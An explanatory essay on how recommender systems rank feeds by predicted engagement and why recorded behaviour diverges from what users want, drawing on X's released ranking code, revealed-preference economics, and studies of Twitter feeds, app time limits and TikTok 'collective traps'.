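# What people want from internet services, and why it is harder to specify than clicks are to measure

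## What do internet services measure, and why was that taken to show what users want?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large number and orders them for a user. Such systems produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix. Most work by predicting engagement, meaning whatever a user does with an item that the service can record, such as a click, a like, a comment or the number of seconds spent watching. People may want something else from these services, such as to learn, keep up with friends or get better at something, and some would like to spend less time on them. How far recorded behaviour shows what people want is a question for economists and philosophers as well as engineers. Researchers who try to give AI systems goals that match human values face a similar question.

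### From predictions to a feed

X (2026), the company that used to be Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes that feed a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble things the user has engaged with before. It throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile, and so on through fifteen actions in the May 2026 release. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number the company has set for that action, and adds up the results:

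score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Actions that suggest annoyance, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, carry negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a feed has two posts to order and uses three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 5, and hiding the post −20. The first post is a friend's hiking photo and the second is a quarrel about a local election. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the real kind.)

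| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Election quarrel | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With the first set of weights, the photo scores well above the quarrel. Doubling the weight on replies puts the quarrel first; the order switches once that weight passes 9. The ranking changes because someone at the company changed one weight, while the user and the posts stayed the same. The predictions may be perfectly accurate in both cases.

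According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code X released in August 2026, a like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link to the post 20, and a report −234. These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, so the circulating claim that one report cancelled 468 likes was wrong. Reports are very rare, and rare actions need large weights to have any effect. If the chance that a given user will report a post is one in ten thousand, the report term lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as a fall of five percentage points in the chance of a like.

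The sum alone does not determine the order of posts. In the same release, X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by 0.75 and lowered the scores of the second and later posts by any one author, so that a single prolific account could not fill the screen.

### Four senses of "maximise"

People often say that a service maximises clicks, or time, or profit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates four things this could mean. The paper came out of a day-long workshop between academics and people from seven large platforms, so it draws on practical experience that companies seldom publish.

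The highest-level metrics are goals for a whole company or a large team, such as revenue or the number of people who use the service each day. These goals influence decisions at much lower levels. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommender.

The next level down is team goals, which typically cover six to twelve months. The team withholds all its new features from a group of users, called a "holdout", and compares them with everyone else at the end of the period.

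A launch test is shorter, usually one or two weeks, and the company uses it to decide whether to release a single change to all users. It is normally an A/B test. The company randomly splits some of its users into two groups, gives one group the changed feed, leaves the other with the old one, and compares the averages. Because the split is random, any difference in behavior larger than chance would explain was caused by the change. The ranking formula, with its predictions and weights, is at the bottom.

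The levels can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube once ranked trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than the holdout group. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time in a two-week launch test, it would probably have rejected it, even though the change eventually increased watch time.

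A company might sincerely aim at retention (whether users keep coming back over weeks or months) and still rank by likes and replies, because those are what it can predict for each post. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to weight these predictions to maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, while ordinary usage data mixes up the effect of the posts with differences between the people who see them. The workshop's participants broadly agreed, however, that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking something, predict return visits better than a quick tap. Tests have also found that users return more to feeds ranked by predicted engagement than to chronological ones.

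### Why behaviour counted as evidence

None of the four levels contains a term for what users want. They relate to it through an assumption that economists worked out long before feeds existed.

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson published a short paper on consumer behaviour. Economists of the time explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases themselves. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B was affordable, the shopper has put A ahead of B. To be consistent, the same shopper must never buy B at prices where A is also affordable. From this condition, now called the weak axiom, Samuelson could derive much of the standard theory of demand without relying on utility. He later named the approach revealed preference. A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they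 choose.

Inferring what people want from what they choose requires assuming that their wishes stay the same from one choice to the next, that they knew what the options were, and that they did not make a mistake. Someone buying milk at a supermarket mostly meets these conditions, but all three are harder to meet in a feed. A user may watch clips late at night and regret it the next morning. The recommender determines which videos appear, so the fact that someone did not watch a video means nothing if they were never shown it. And a click on a headline that promises more than the article delivers shows, at most, that the user wanted the article the headline described.

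The Indian economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses. Suppose both stay silent because they live by a code of loyalty. An observer who infers their preferences from their behaviour will conclude that each prefers silence when the other is silent, when in fact each would prefer to confess. The choice was stable, informed and free of error, but it still did not show what the chooser preferred. People also act from duty, habit and manners, as when someone dutifully replies to every post by a lonely uncle. Under Sen's argument, choices can still be evidence of preferences, but the two can't be treated as the same thing.

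Engineers had good reasons to accept these problems. Behavioural data cost almost nothing to record, arrive within seconds, and cover every user and nearly every item, whereas a survey covers only a small fraction of what people see. Behaviour also changes quickly enough for a two-week test to detect.

Going by what people choose also has a serious political appeal, because otherwise somebody has to decide for them. An engineer who ranks opera above wrestling because opera is better for people owes them an explanation, while one who counts minutes watched seems to owe them nothing, since the viewers made the decision. Liberals have long distrusted officials who claim to know what is good for others, and they seem to have little reason to trust a product manager more.

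That defence is only partly right. In the example above, nothing in the user's behaviour determined whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 10. The company has to decide which actions count and how much, and it could decide well or badly without overruling any of the user's clicks.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what they would want after considering their goals and values with enough time and information. Both can differ from what the person does, and from each other. Suppose a woman watches poker videos for two hours most evenings but tells a survey that she would like Spanish lessons instead. If she had a quiet week to think about it, she might conclude that she can do without the Spanish and that she misses playing cards with her brother. Researchers have measured gaps between what people choose online and how they judge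 it afterwards, though reflective preferences are much harder to measure than stated ones.

When a company ranks by engagement because it cannot directly observe what users want, it is using engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity it optimises in place of its real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which used to track something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target.

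### How companies revised the measure

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendation system in early 2011, Business Insider reports, the team prioritised video views above everything else and had a machine-learning system maximise clicks. Views surged, which looked like success until the team studied what users were doing and found a lot of frustrated people clicking. In an account published by BusinessWorld, Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster that makes the product go much faster in whichever direction you point it.

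In March 2012 YouTube switched its metric from views to time spent. Goodrow argued that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. This is nearly Samuelson's version of revealed preference, with time in place of money. Time spent is a better measure than clicks, since a viewer can leave a disappointing video after ten seconds. But the argument depends on the same conditions, and it treats an evening someone meant to spend otherwise as one they were glad to spend on YouTube.

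YouTube's public explanation also concerned growth. In a post for video creators, YouTube (2012) noted that viewers watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, that the average household also watched several hours of television a day, and that YouTube therefore had a lot of growing to do. The company used watch time to represent both value to viewers and its own growth, and the figure alone could not distinguish between the two.

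YouTube made the change in suggested videos first and then in search, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. In a later account cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Goodrow said that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Some video makers responded by padding their videos. YouTube had to tell them that a longer video does not necessarily earn more watch time, because viewers get bored, and asked them to avoid "questionable optimization strategies". By 2019 the company was working on another metric, "quality watch time", but Fortune found that it had not yet decided how the metric would work.

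In January 2018 Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to stop focusing on helping people find relevant content and start helping them have more meaningful social interactions (NPR, 2018). Facebook was trying to name something people value and build towards it, and it accepted a drop in use to do so. At the end of the month it said that changes to the feed had reduced the time users spent on Facebook by roughly 5% (Fortune, 2018).

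But a ranking formula has no input for meaning. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) fairly accurately described the change as a move away from time spent and towards engagement such as comments. In terms of the earlier example, Facebook raised the weight on replies. That promotes both friends' news and quarrels, since people reply to both. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2021 Facebook removed all the weight it had put on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

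In 2026 the general method is still the one in the formula. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, but the researchers Engadget spoke to doubted that the January 2026 release would help much in understanding how the service works. Later releases showed more. By August the model was predicting about sixty things per post, by JOPR's count, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

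X keeps changing the weights in its ranking. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists five successive values for the "not interested" button, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and it says that predicted replies to these posts do not count in the ranking, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this was on. Reply-fishing is much the same problem that YouTube had with padded videos fourteen years earlier.

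Less public information is available about the other large services, and it is a little older. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most large platforms ranked their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, usually combined with scores for item quality. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop also used item-level surveys, which ask users about a particular item, for instance whether a post was worth their time.

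### A different target

These revisions all replaced one kind of recorded behaviour with another, or mixed several. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* asked for a different sort of target. It was written for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort would do the most good, and argued that the biggest recommenders optimise numbers that are easy to measure but "only weakly correlated with what users care about".

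One proposal for an aligned recommender would have it optimise more for what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate, and less for what they want in the moment. This is reflective preference, here called "extrapolated volition". Under the same proposal, a better-aligned system would also take less effort to supervise, since hardly anyone bothers with the detailed settings that services already offer, and would be less likely to do its users serious harm, for example by showing them something traumatising.

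The essay is stronger as a statement of the problem than as evidence for it. Vendrov and Nixon gave no figure for the weak correlation. They had also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships and political radicalisation, but in 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for such concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument did not strongly depend on it, which is fair, because a feed can fall well short of what its users would choose on reflection without causing such harms.

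Some of their proposals look quite feasible. Once a month, a service could show users how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, let them set the division they would like, and steer towards it. Their most ambitious example was a recommender that users could talk to about their long-term goals, such as "become more physically fit" or "spend more time with friends". It would then adjust its suggestions slightly, for example with more instructional videos or more insistent alerts about good social events nearby. To check whether this had worked, the service would need information from months later, mostly about users' lives away from screens, to show whether they had got fitter or seen more of their friends.

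## How far do people's choices online depart from what they say they want?

Vendrov and Nixon wrote in 2019 that what recommenders optimise is only weakly correlated with what users care about, but they gave no figure. Researchers have since tried to measure the gap. Some asked people about individual posts, others let people lock their own phones and watched what changed, and one group asked students what it would be worth to them if an app disappeared for everybody. The results can't be averaged into a single figure because the studies measured different things. For example, someone might want to see nearly every post in their feed and still think they spend too long reading it.

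### Single posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the feed Twitter ranks for each user with a chronological one. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users from a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while a panel hid the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the posts, shuffled together.

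People choose whom they follow, so someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts even in a chronological feed. Only the difference between the chronological and ranked posts shows what Twitter's ranking added.

For each post, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). They also rated the author's emotions and their own. For political posts, they rated how far the post leaned left or right and said whether it attacked the other side. The table shows how much the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which reflect how much the chronological feeds varied between participants. Social scientists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

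| What participants reported | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| The author sounded angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The post made the reader angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| The post was strongly partisan | +0.24 | – |
| The post was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| The reader wanted to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants said they wanted the political posts picked by Twitter's ranking less than the political posts in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed.

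For posts of all kinds, though, they slightly preferred the ranked feed. The gain over simply showing the newest posts was 0.06, which is small for a system meant to pick things people will like, but this result doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally shows people what they don't want. The ranked feed also made readers a little happier (+0.12), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

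Milli and colleagues didn't record what their participants clicked on. The evidence that people engage more with the ranked feed comes from Twitter's experiments on other users. Some of the −0.18 may therefore come from poor predictions, since a ranking based on bad predictions would also show people posts they did not want, even if their clicks and opinions agreed. But the two feeds also shared an average of 2.35 of their ten posts, according to the study's preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), and this overlap makes the two methods of choosing posts look more alike than they are.

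The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). They felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked posts (−0.17), but they reported this straight after each post. In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and co-authors changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how much users disliked the other party.

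### A feed made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so posts 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, kept the ten with the highest scores, and broke ties at random. The posts in this feed expressed less anger, anxiety and partisanship, and more happiness, than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

The new feed was also closer to the reader's own politics. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other political side. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either party. People who could choose their posts one by one would apparently enjoy their feeds more and hear less from those they disagree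 with.

How far people's choices depart from their stated preferences may depend on the kind of group involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own ethnic group without thinking but favour their own party on purpose, in which case asking them to reflect would reduce only the first bias.

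The feed had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed had far fewer attacks and no extra tilt towards the reader's own party. This fairly small change to the rule seems to remove much of the problem, at least in this sample. Unlike the main comparison, all of this was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to the analysis before seeing the data.

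### Twitter since 2023

The ranking model that Milli and colleagues tested no longer exists. In 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, while X's current model predicts about sixty. X also gives a lot of weight to the "not interested" button, which lets users say directly what they don't want. By Mick's reading of the code in early December 2026, a one-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance that a user will press it outweighs a 78-point rise in the predicted chance of a like. X has also written, but not switched on, a rule that would cut the scores of posts from strangers by 70% if they attract more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or unusually many link clicks. X calls this "negativity".

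For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked participants about general values instead of individual posts. Participants rated how much they cared about each of 19 values from a standard list, including tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and the researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They then compared participants' ratings with the values in the feeds by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

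The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with the users' own values (0.30). But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats (−0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans), and when the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

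Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Their participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran against their values on average, presumably often because they were arguing. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so someone who replies to posts they can't stand could be shown more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers themselves want a causal test, and the data are thin. They cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 7% of these were replies.

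### Flattering answers and unwatched films

People who answer surveys may want to look good, to the researcher or to themselves. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and it is one reason economists have preferred to watch what people buy. If people think it respectable to dislike political quarrels, some participants in the Twitter study may have said they didn't want posts they would have enjoyed reading. The gap between what they chose and what they wanted would then be smaller than it looks. Milli and colleagues mention that cues from a study can influence what people say they want, and their design doesn't rule this out.

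Their third feed is some evidence against a strong version of the objection. Participants turned down attacks on their own side but kept about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's ranking had given them. If they had wanted to look high-minded, we would expect them to have turned down both. Their friends may still think well of the choice they made. The wording probably matters too, since people have less reason to pose when asked whether they want more posts like this one than when asked whether they should read more history.

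It is better still to find the gap without asking people anything, and an old DVD rental service made this possible because its customers in effect chose each film twice. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman analysed four months of records from an online rental company in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009). Customers picked films on the website for some future evening, received the discs by post, then chose when to watch each one and sent it back afterwards.

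The three researchers distinguished films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, from films they simply want to watch, such as action films. The same customers kept "should" films significantly longer than "want" films before returning them. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they rented them if they had rented the "should" film first. This second effect was small, raising the chance of a reversal by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%.

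Survey answers can't explain any of this, but other innocent explanations are possible. A three-hour documentary may need a free evening, and a customer may keep the disc for ten days before having one. Someone may also order a Bergman film because they like to think of themselves as a person who watches Bergman, even when no researcher is asking. As customers gained experience with the service, the extra time they held the worthy films shrank, which Milkman and her co-authors took as a sign that people can learn about their own impatience.

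Most of what a feed records resembles the choice about tonight. Deciding to follow an account comes closest to the choice made in advance. That could be why, in Epstein and colleagues' data, the accounts people followed fitted their values much better than the posts X promoted from those accounts.

### Time spent

People can also spend more or less time on an app than they planned. In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. The participants installed an Android app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists call all of this social media, though much of what people do in a browser is not social media.

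They use "addiction" to mean habit combined with a self-control problem. Habit here means that using something today makes a person use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use something more than they would have chosen beforehand. The experiment tested for each separately.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants for three weeks, at $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. These people used the apps 56 minutes, or 39%, less per day than the others. After the payments stopped, their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. If the money had been the only thing holding them back, their use would have returned to normal at once, but using the apps less for a while had made it easier to keep using them less.

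To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most participants either had to wait before reopening it or could not reopen it that day. A person who sets such a limit expects to want more time on the app tomorrow than they now want themselves to have. Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants said they would give up a payment of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

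Setting a limit on watching is also a choice, so anyone who relies on revealed preference must account for both the desire to watch and the desire to be stopped. Economists can show that these preferences conflict, but whether the limit should override the urge to keep watching is a separate question that philosophers have long debated.

The best-known figure from this research is that self-control problems account for 31% of use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in the original *Digital Addiction* paper, did not observe this directly but derived it from a model that combines the two experiments. In the model, people in the moment act as if each minute on the apps were worth a bit more to them than they thought when planning ahead. The researchers call this extra value temptation and assume that the limits remove all of it. Under that assumption, the direct effect of temptation is 24.3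 minutes a day, the amount by which the limits reduced use in the first three weeks.

Habit then makes the effect larger, because every minute of tempted use today leads to some more use later. The payment experiment shows by how much. From the way its effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 to 12, the economists estimated that about 30% of a habit survives from one three-week period to the next. With their estimate of how strongly habit drives use, each minute of regular daily use ends up supporting another 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes support a further 0.24, and so on, until the total is nearly double the direct effect:

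24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The average participant had used the apps for 153 minutes a day, and 48 is 31% of that.

So about half of the 31% comes from the experiment with limits and the other half from extrapolation. If habits fade when people use an app less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank slightly, which casts some doubt on the extrapolation. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to keep to the limits. Other assumptions probably make the figure too low. For instance, many participants could override their limits after a short wait, so the limits can't have removed all temptation. The researchers also tried other versions of the model, and most gave larger effects.

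In the final weeks of the study, after the last survey, 78% of participants still had limits that would have cut into their earlier use, which suggests they weren't just trying to please the researchers. The surveys did walk them through setting limits, though, and the economists expect that the tool alone would have achieved less. It is harder to explain why only 5% of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to restrict their phone use. Perhaps the available apps were too easy to get round, or the lost time didn't bother people enough to look for one.

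Even if the result is taken at face value, people would have chosen 69% of their use in advance, or about an hour and three quarters a day. About 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in the 2021 paper) and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. A service that cut everyone's time by a third would help some users and annoy many others.

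People spent about half of the time they saved through limits on other apps on the same phone. The payment group reported somewhat higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither group reported a significant change in happiness or satisfaction with life. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the total benefit to users are higher, from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform, so people can use something too much and still be better off for having it.

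The participants were all adults who chose to take part after seeing advertisements on Facebook or Instagram. The economists ran the study at the start of the pandemic, when many people had more free time than usual, although participants' answers about 2019 didn't suggest that their self-control had been much better then. Short videos have spread widely since the study.

### The service as a whole

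In the experiments described so far, people could have acted on what they said they wanted by scrolling past a post or putting the phone away. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for a wish that people cannot fulfil alone. They surveyed American college students about TikTok and Instagram and found that many used apps they would rather did not exist.

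The students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To discourage exaggeration, the researchers told them that a computer would draw a price at random. Students who had asked for less than that price might be picked to deactivate and receive the full amount drawn, while those who had asked for more would get nothing. Asking for too much could therefore lose a student a good offer but never raise the payment. TikTok users asked for $55 on average (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

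Next, the students imagined that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. The average price fell to $39, as one would expect if part of TikTok's value comes from having friends on it.

Finally, the students chose whether TikTok should stay on or be switched off for four weeks for all participating students at their university, themselves included. TikTok users would have paid an average of $24 to have it switched off. The average was $43 when students who didn't use TikTok were included.

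It looks odd for the same people to demand $55 to leave TikTok and offer $24 to get rid of it. But the two sums start from different places. The $55 compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. The $24 compares using it with a campus where nobody does. If the second situation is worth zero to the average user, the rest follows by subtraction:

| Situation | Value to the average user |
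|---|---|
| TikTok is off for everyone | $0 |
| Everyone uses TikTok, including this student | −$24 |
| Everyone uses TikTok except this student | −$79 |

A student acting alone can choose only between the last two rows. She can keep the app and be $24 worse off than on a campus without it, or delete it and be $79 worse off. So she sensibly keeps it and opens it every day. TikTok will record her as an active user, and nothing she could do with her own account would show that she'd prefer the first row.

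Agreeing to leave together probably wouldn't be enough for students. With the others gone, the average user would still want $39 to stay away, so each would be tempted to go back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Sen's lecture. Students could face it even if they had perfect self-control and their feeds showed them only posts they wanted to see.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked TikTok and Instagram users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. According to the manuscript version of their paper, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users mentioned. A third of these TikTok users also mentioned addiction, so the two problems overlap.

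The result was weaker for Instagram. Its users asked for $47 to quit while others stayed, and would have paid only $6 to have it switched off for everyone. Fewer than half (46%) wanted it off, compared with 60% for TikTok.

The dollar amounts call for caution. People usually ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so the $55 doesn't mean that students would have bought a TikTok subscription at that price. The campus-wide switch-off also never took place. The researchers had promised it only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and they never recruited enough. Their instructions made it sound likely, which they concede was close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance at 45% on average. Those who thought it likelier did not value the app more, which is mildly reassuring. Still, students who offer $24 towards something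 that will probably not happen may not be willing to pay that much when they have to hand over the money.

The sample was also narrow. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join a study about deactivating, and most participants were women. People willing to leave an app for a month are presumably less attached to it than people who refuse. The researchers could check this for Instagram, where 57% of those who agreed to take part said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused. The gap is wide, but 39% is still a large share of users to wish that a product they use didn't exist.

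The researchers asked another group of students the same questions about map apps such as Google Maps, to test whether the first group was just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of watching their friends stare at phones. The second group wanted to keep the maps, for themselves and for everyone else.

Students might also like the idea of everybody going without TikTok for four weeks but not want it gone permanently. Answers to a more general question fit this explanation for TikTok but not for Instagram. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, though 60% had wanted to switch it off for a month. Among Instagram users, the share rose from 46% to 57%. The answers depend too much on the wording of the question to establish the exact proportion of users in the trap, but it was at least 33% on every version.

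## Why can a well-meaning service not read users' wishes from their behaviour?

The people who run a service may sincerely want to make its users better off but have little to go on except records of their behaviour. Goodrow relied on such records when he argued that people who spend more time on YouTube must be getting more value from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models a service that aims only at its users' welfare, deliberately leaving out advertising and profit. Such a service can still make its users worse off, because people who are enjoying themselves and people who can't stop may leave the same record.

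A party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips can't tell from this whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping, even while reaching for the last few, that the host will move the bowl elsewhere. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry. Removing the chips altogether would be a mistake, since most guests want some. An internet service has a harder problem. The host at least knows which bowl holds the chips, but a service chooses from an enormous and changing stock of items and has little or no information about how each one affects the people who view it.

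### A visit in two phases

In the model, a user visits a feed and views one item after another. Two processes govern whether the user goes on to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive one system 1 and the reflective one system 2. They borrow these names from psychology but don't rely on the psychological theory behind them. Four numbers describe the visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
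- *W* is what the user could have got from the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user takes the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want more of it.

The first phase lasts until system 2 loses interest. System 1 makes no difference in this phase, because the user would continue anyway. After each item, interest ends with probability 1 − q, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If that probability is one in five, for example, the average is five items. Each item brings a net gain of v − W.

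In the second phase, system 2 is done but the user may not be able to leave. If the last item didn't appeal to system 1, the user goes at once. With probability p it did, and the user views another item; with probability p² the user views at least two more, and so on. The sum p + p² + p³ + … comes to p/(1 − p). These extra items give system 2 nothing, and each costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

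expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates what system 1 will do, and if the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W is 1 and the feed starts with no moreish items. The table compares this feed with three changed versions.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
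|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

In an A/B test, all three changes would double the average visit. The first doubles what users get out of the feed, while the second eliminates it.

Users of a padded feed need ten items to get done what used to take five, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. They stay longer, but not on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best content available, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer at a lower value per item. The videos that creators padded after YouTube switched to watch time look like the second kind.

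The moreish feed is also at a tipping point. If a team raises p in steps, visits grow from 5 items to 6 (at p = 0.5), then to 9 (at 0.8) and 10 (at 5/6), so every test would look like a success. Meanwhile, the user's utility falls from 5 to 4, 1 and 0. If p rises any further, a visit is worse than no visit, so the user quits and engagement drops from 10 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they suggest that it fits the heavy users who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts. When a service can change only p, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

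Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so moreish content is not necessarily bad. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The best feed for the user then has a p of about 0.55, with visits of 6.2 items and a utility of 6.5, which is better than the original 5. Maximising engagement would push p on to about 0.9, where visits last 14.5 items and utility is back at zero. A team would be right to raise p at first, but it could not tell from visit lengths when to stop, because visits keep getting longer after utility starts to fall.

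Engagement is a good proxy for what users want when no item strongly tempts them to keep consuming and all items have roughly the same value. A service with such items can freely offer users more of them.

### More data of the same kind

Real services record far more than an average, and in the example above the full record would help a little. One visit in ten to the feed that holds interest longer ends after a single item, compared with one in thirty for the moreish feed, because a visit to the moreish feed ends that early only if neither system keeps the user there. An analyst who knew that the model was true could tell the two feeds apart.

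But for other feeds the full record is useless. The length of a visit is the sum of two waits, one that depends on q and one that depends on p, so swapping q and p does not change the distribution of the total. Suppose the value of an item, v, is 4. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, a user views five wanted items and one unwanted item on average, for a utility of 14. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.8, the user views two wanted items and four unwanted ones on average, for a utility of 2. Each possible length of visit is as likely under one feed as under the other, so the service could not tell from even a billion visits which feed it was running. The formula for length also does not include v, so as long as people turn up, the length of their visits carries no information about how good the items are.

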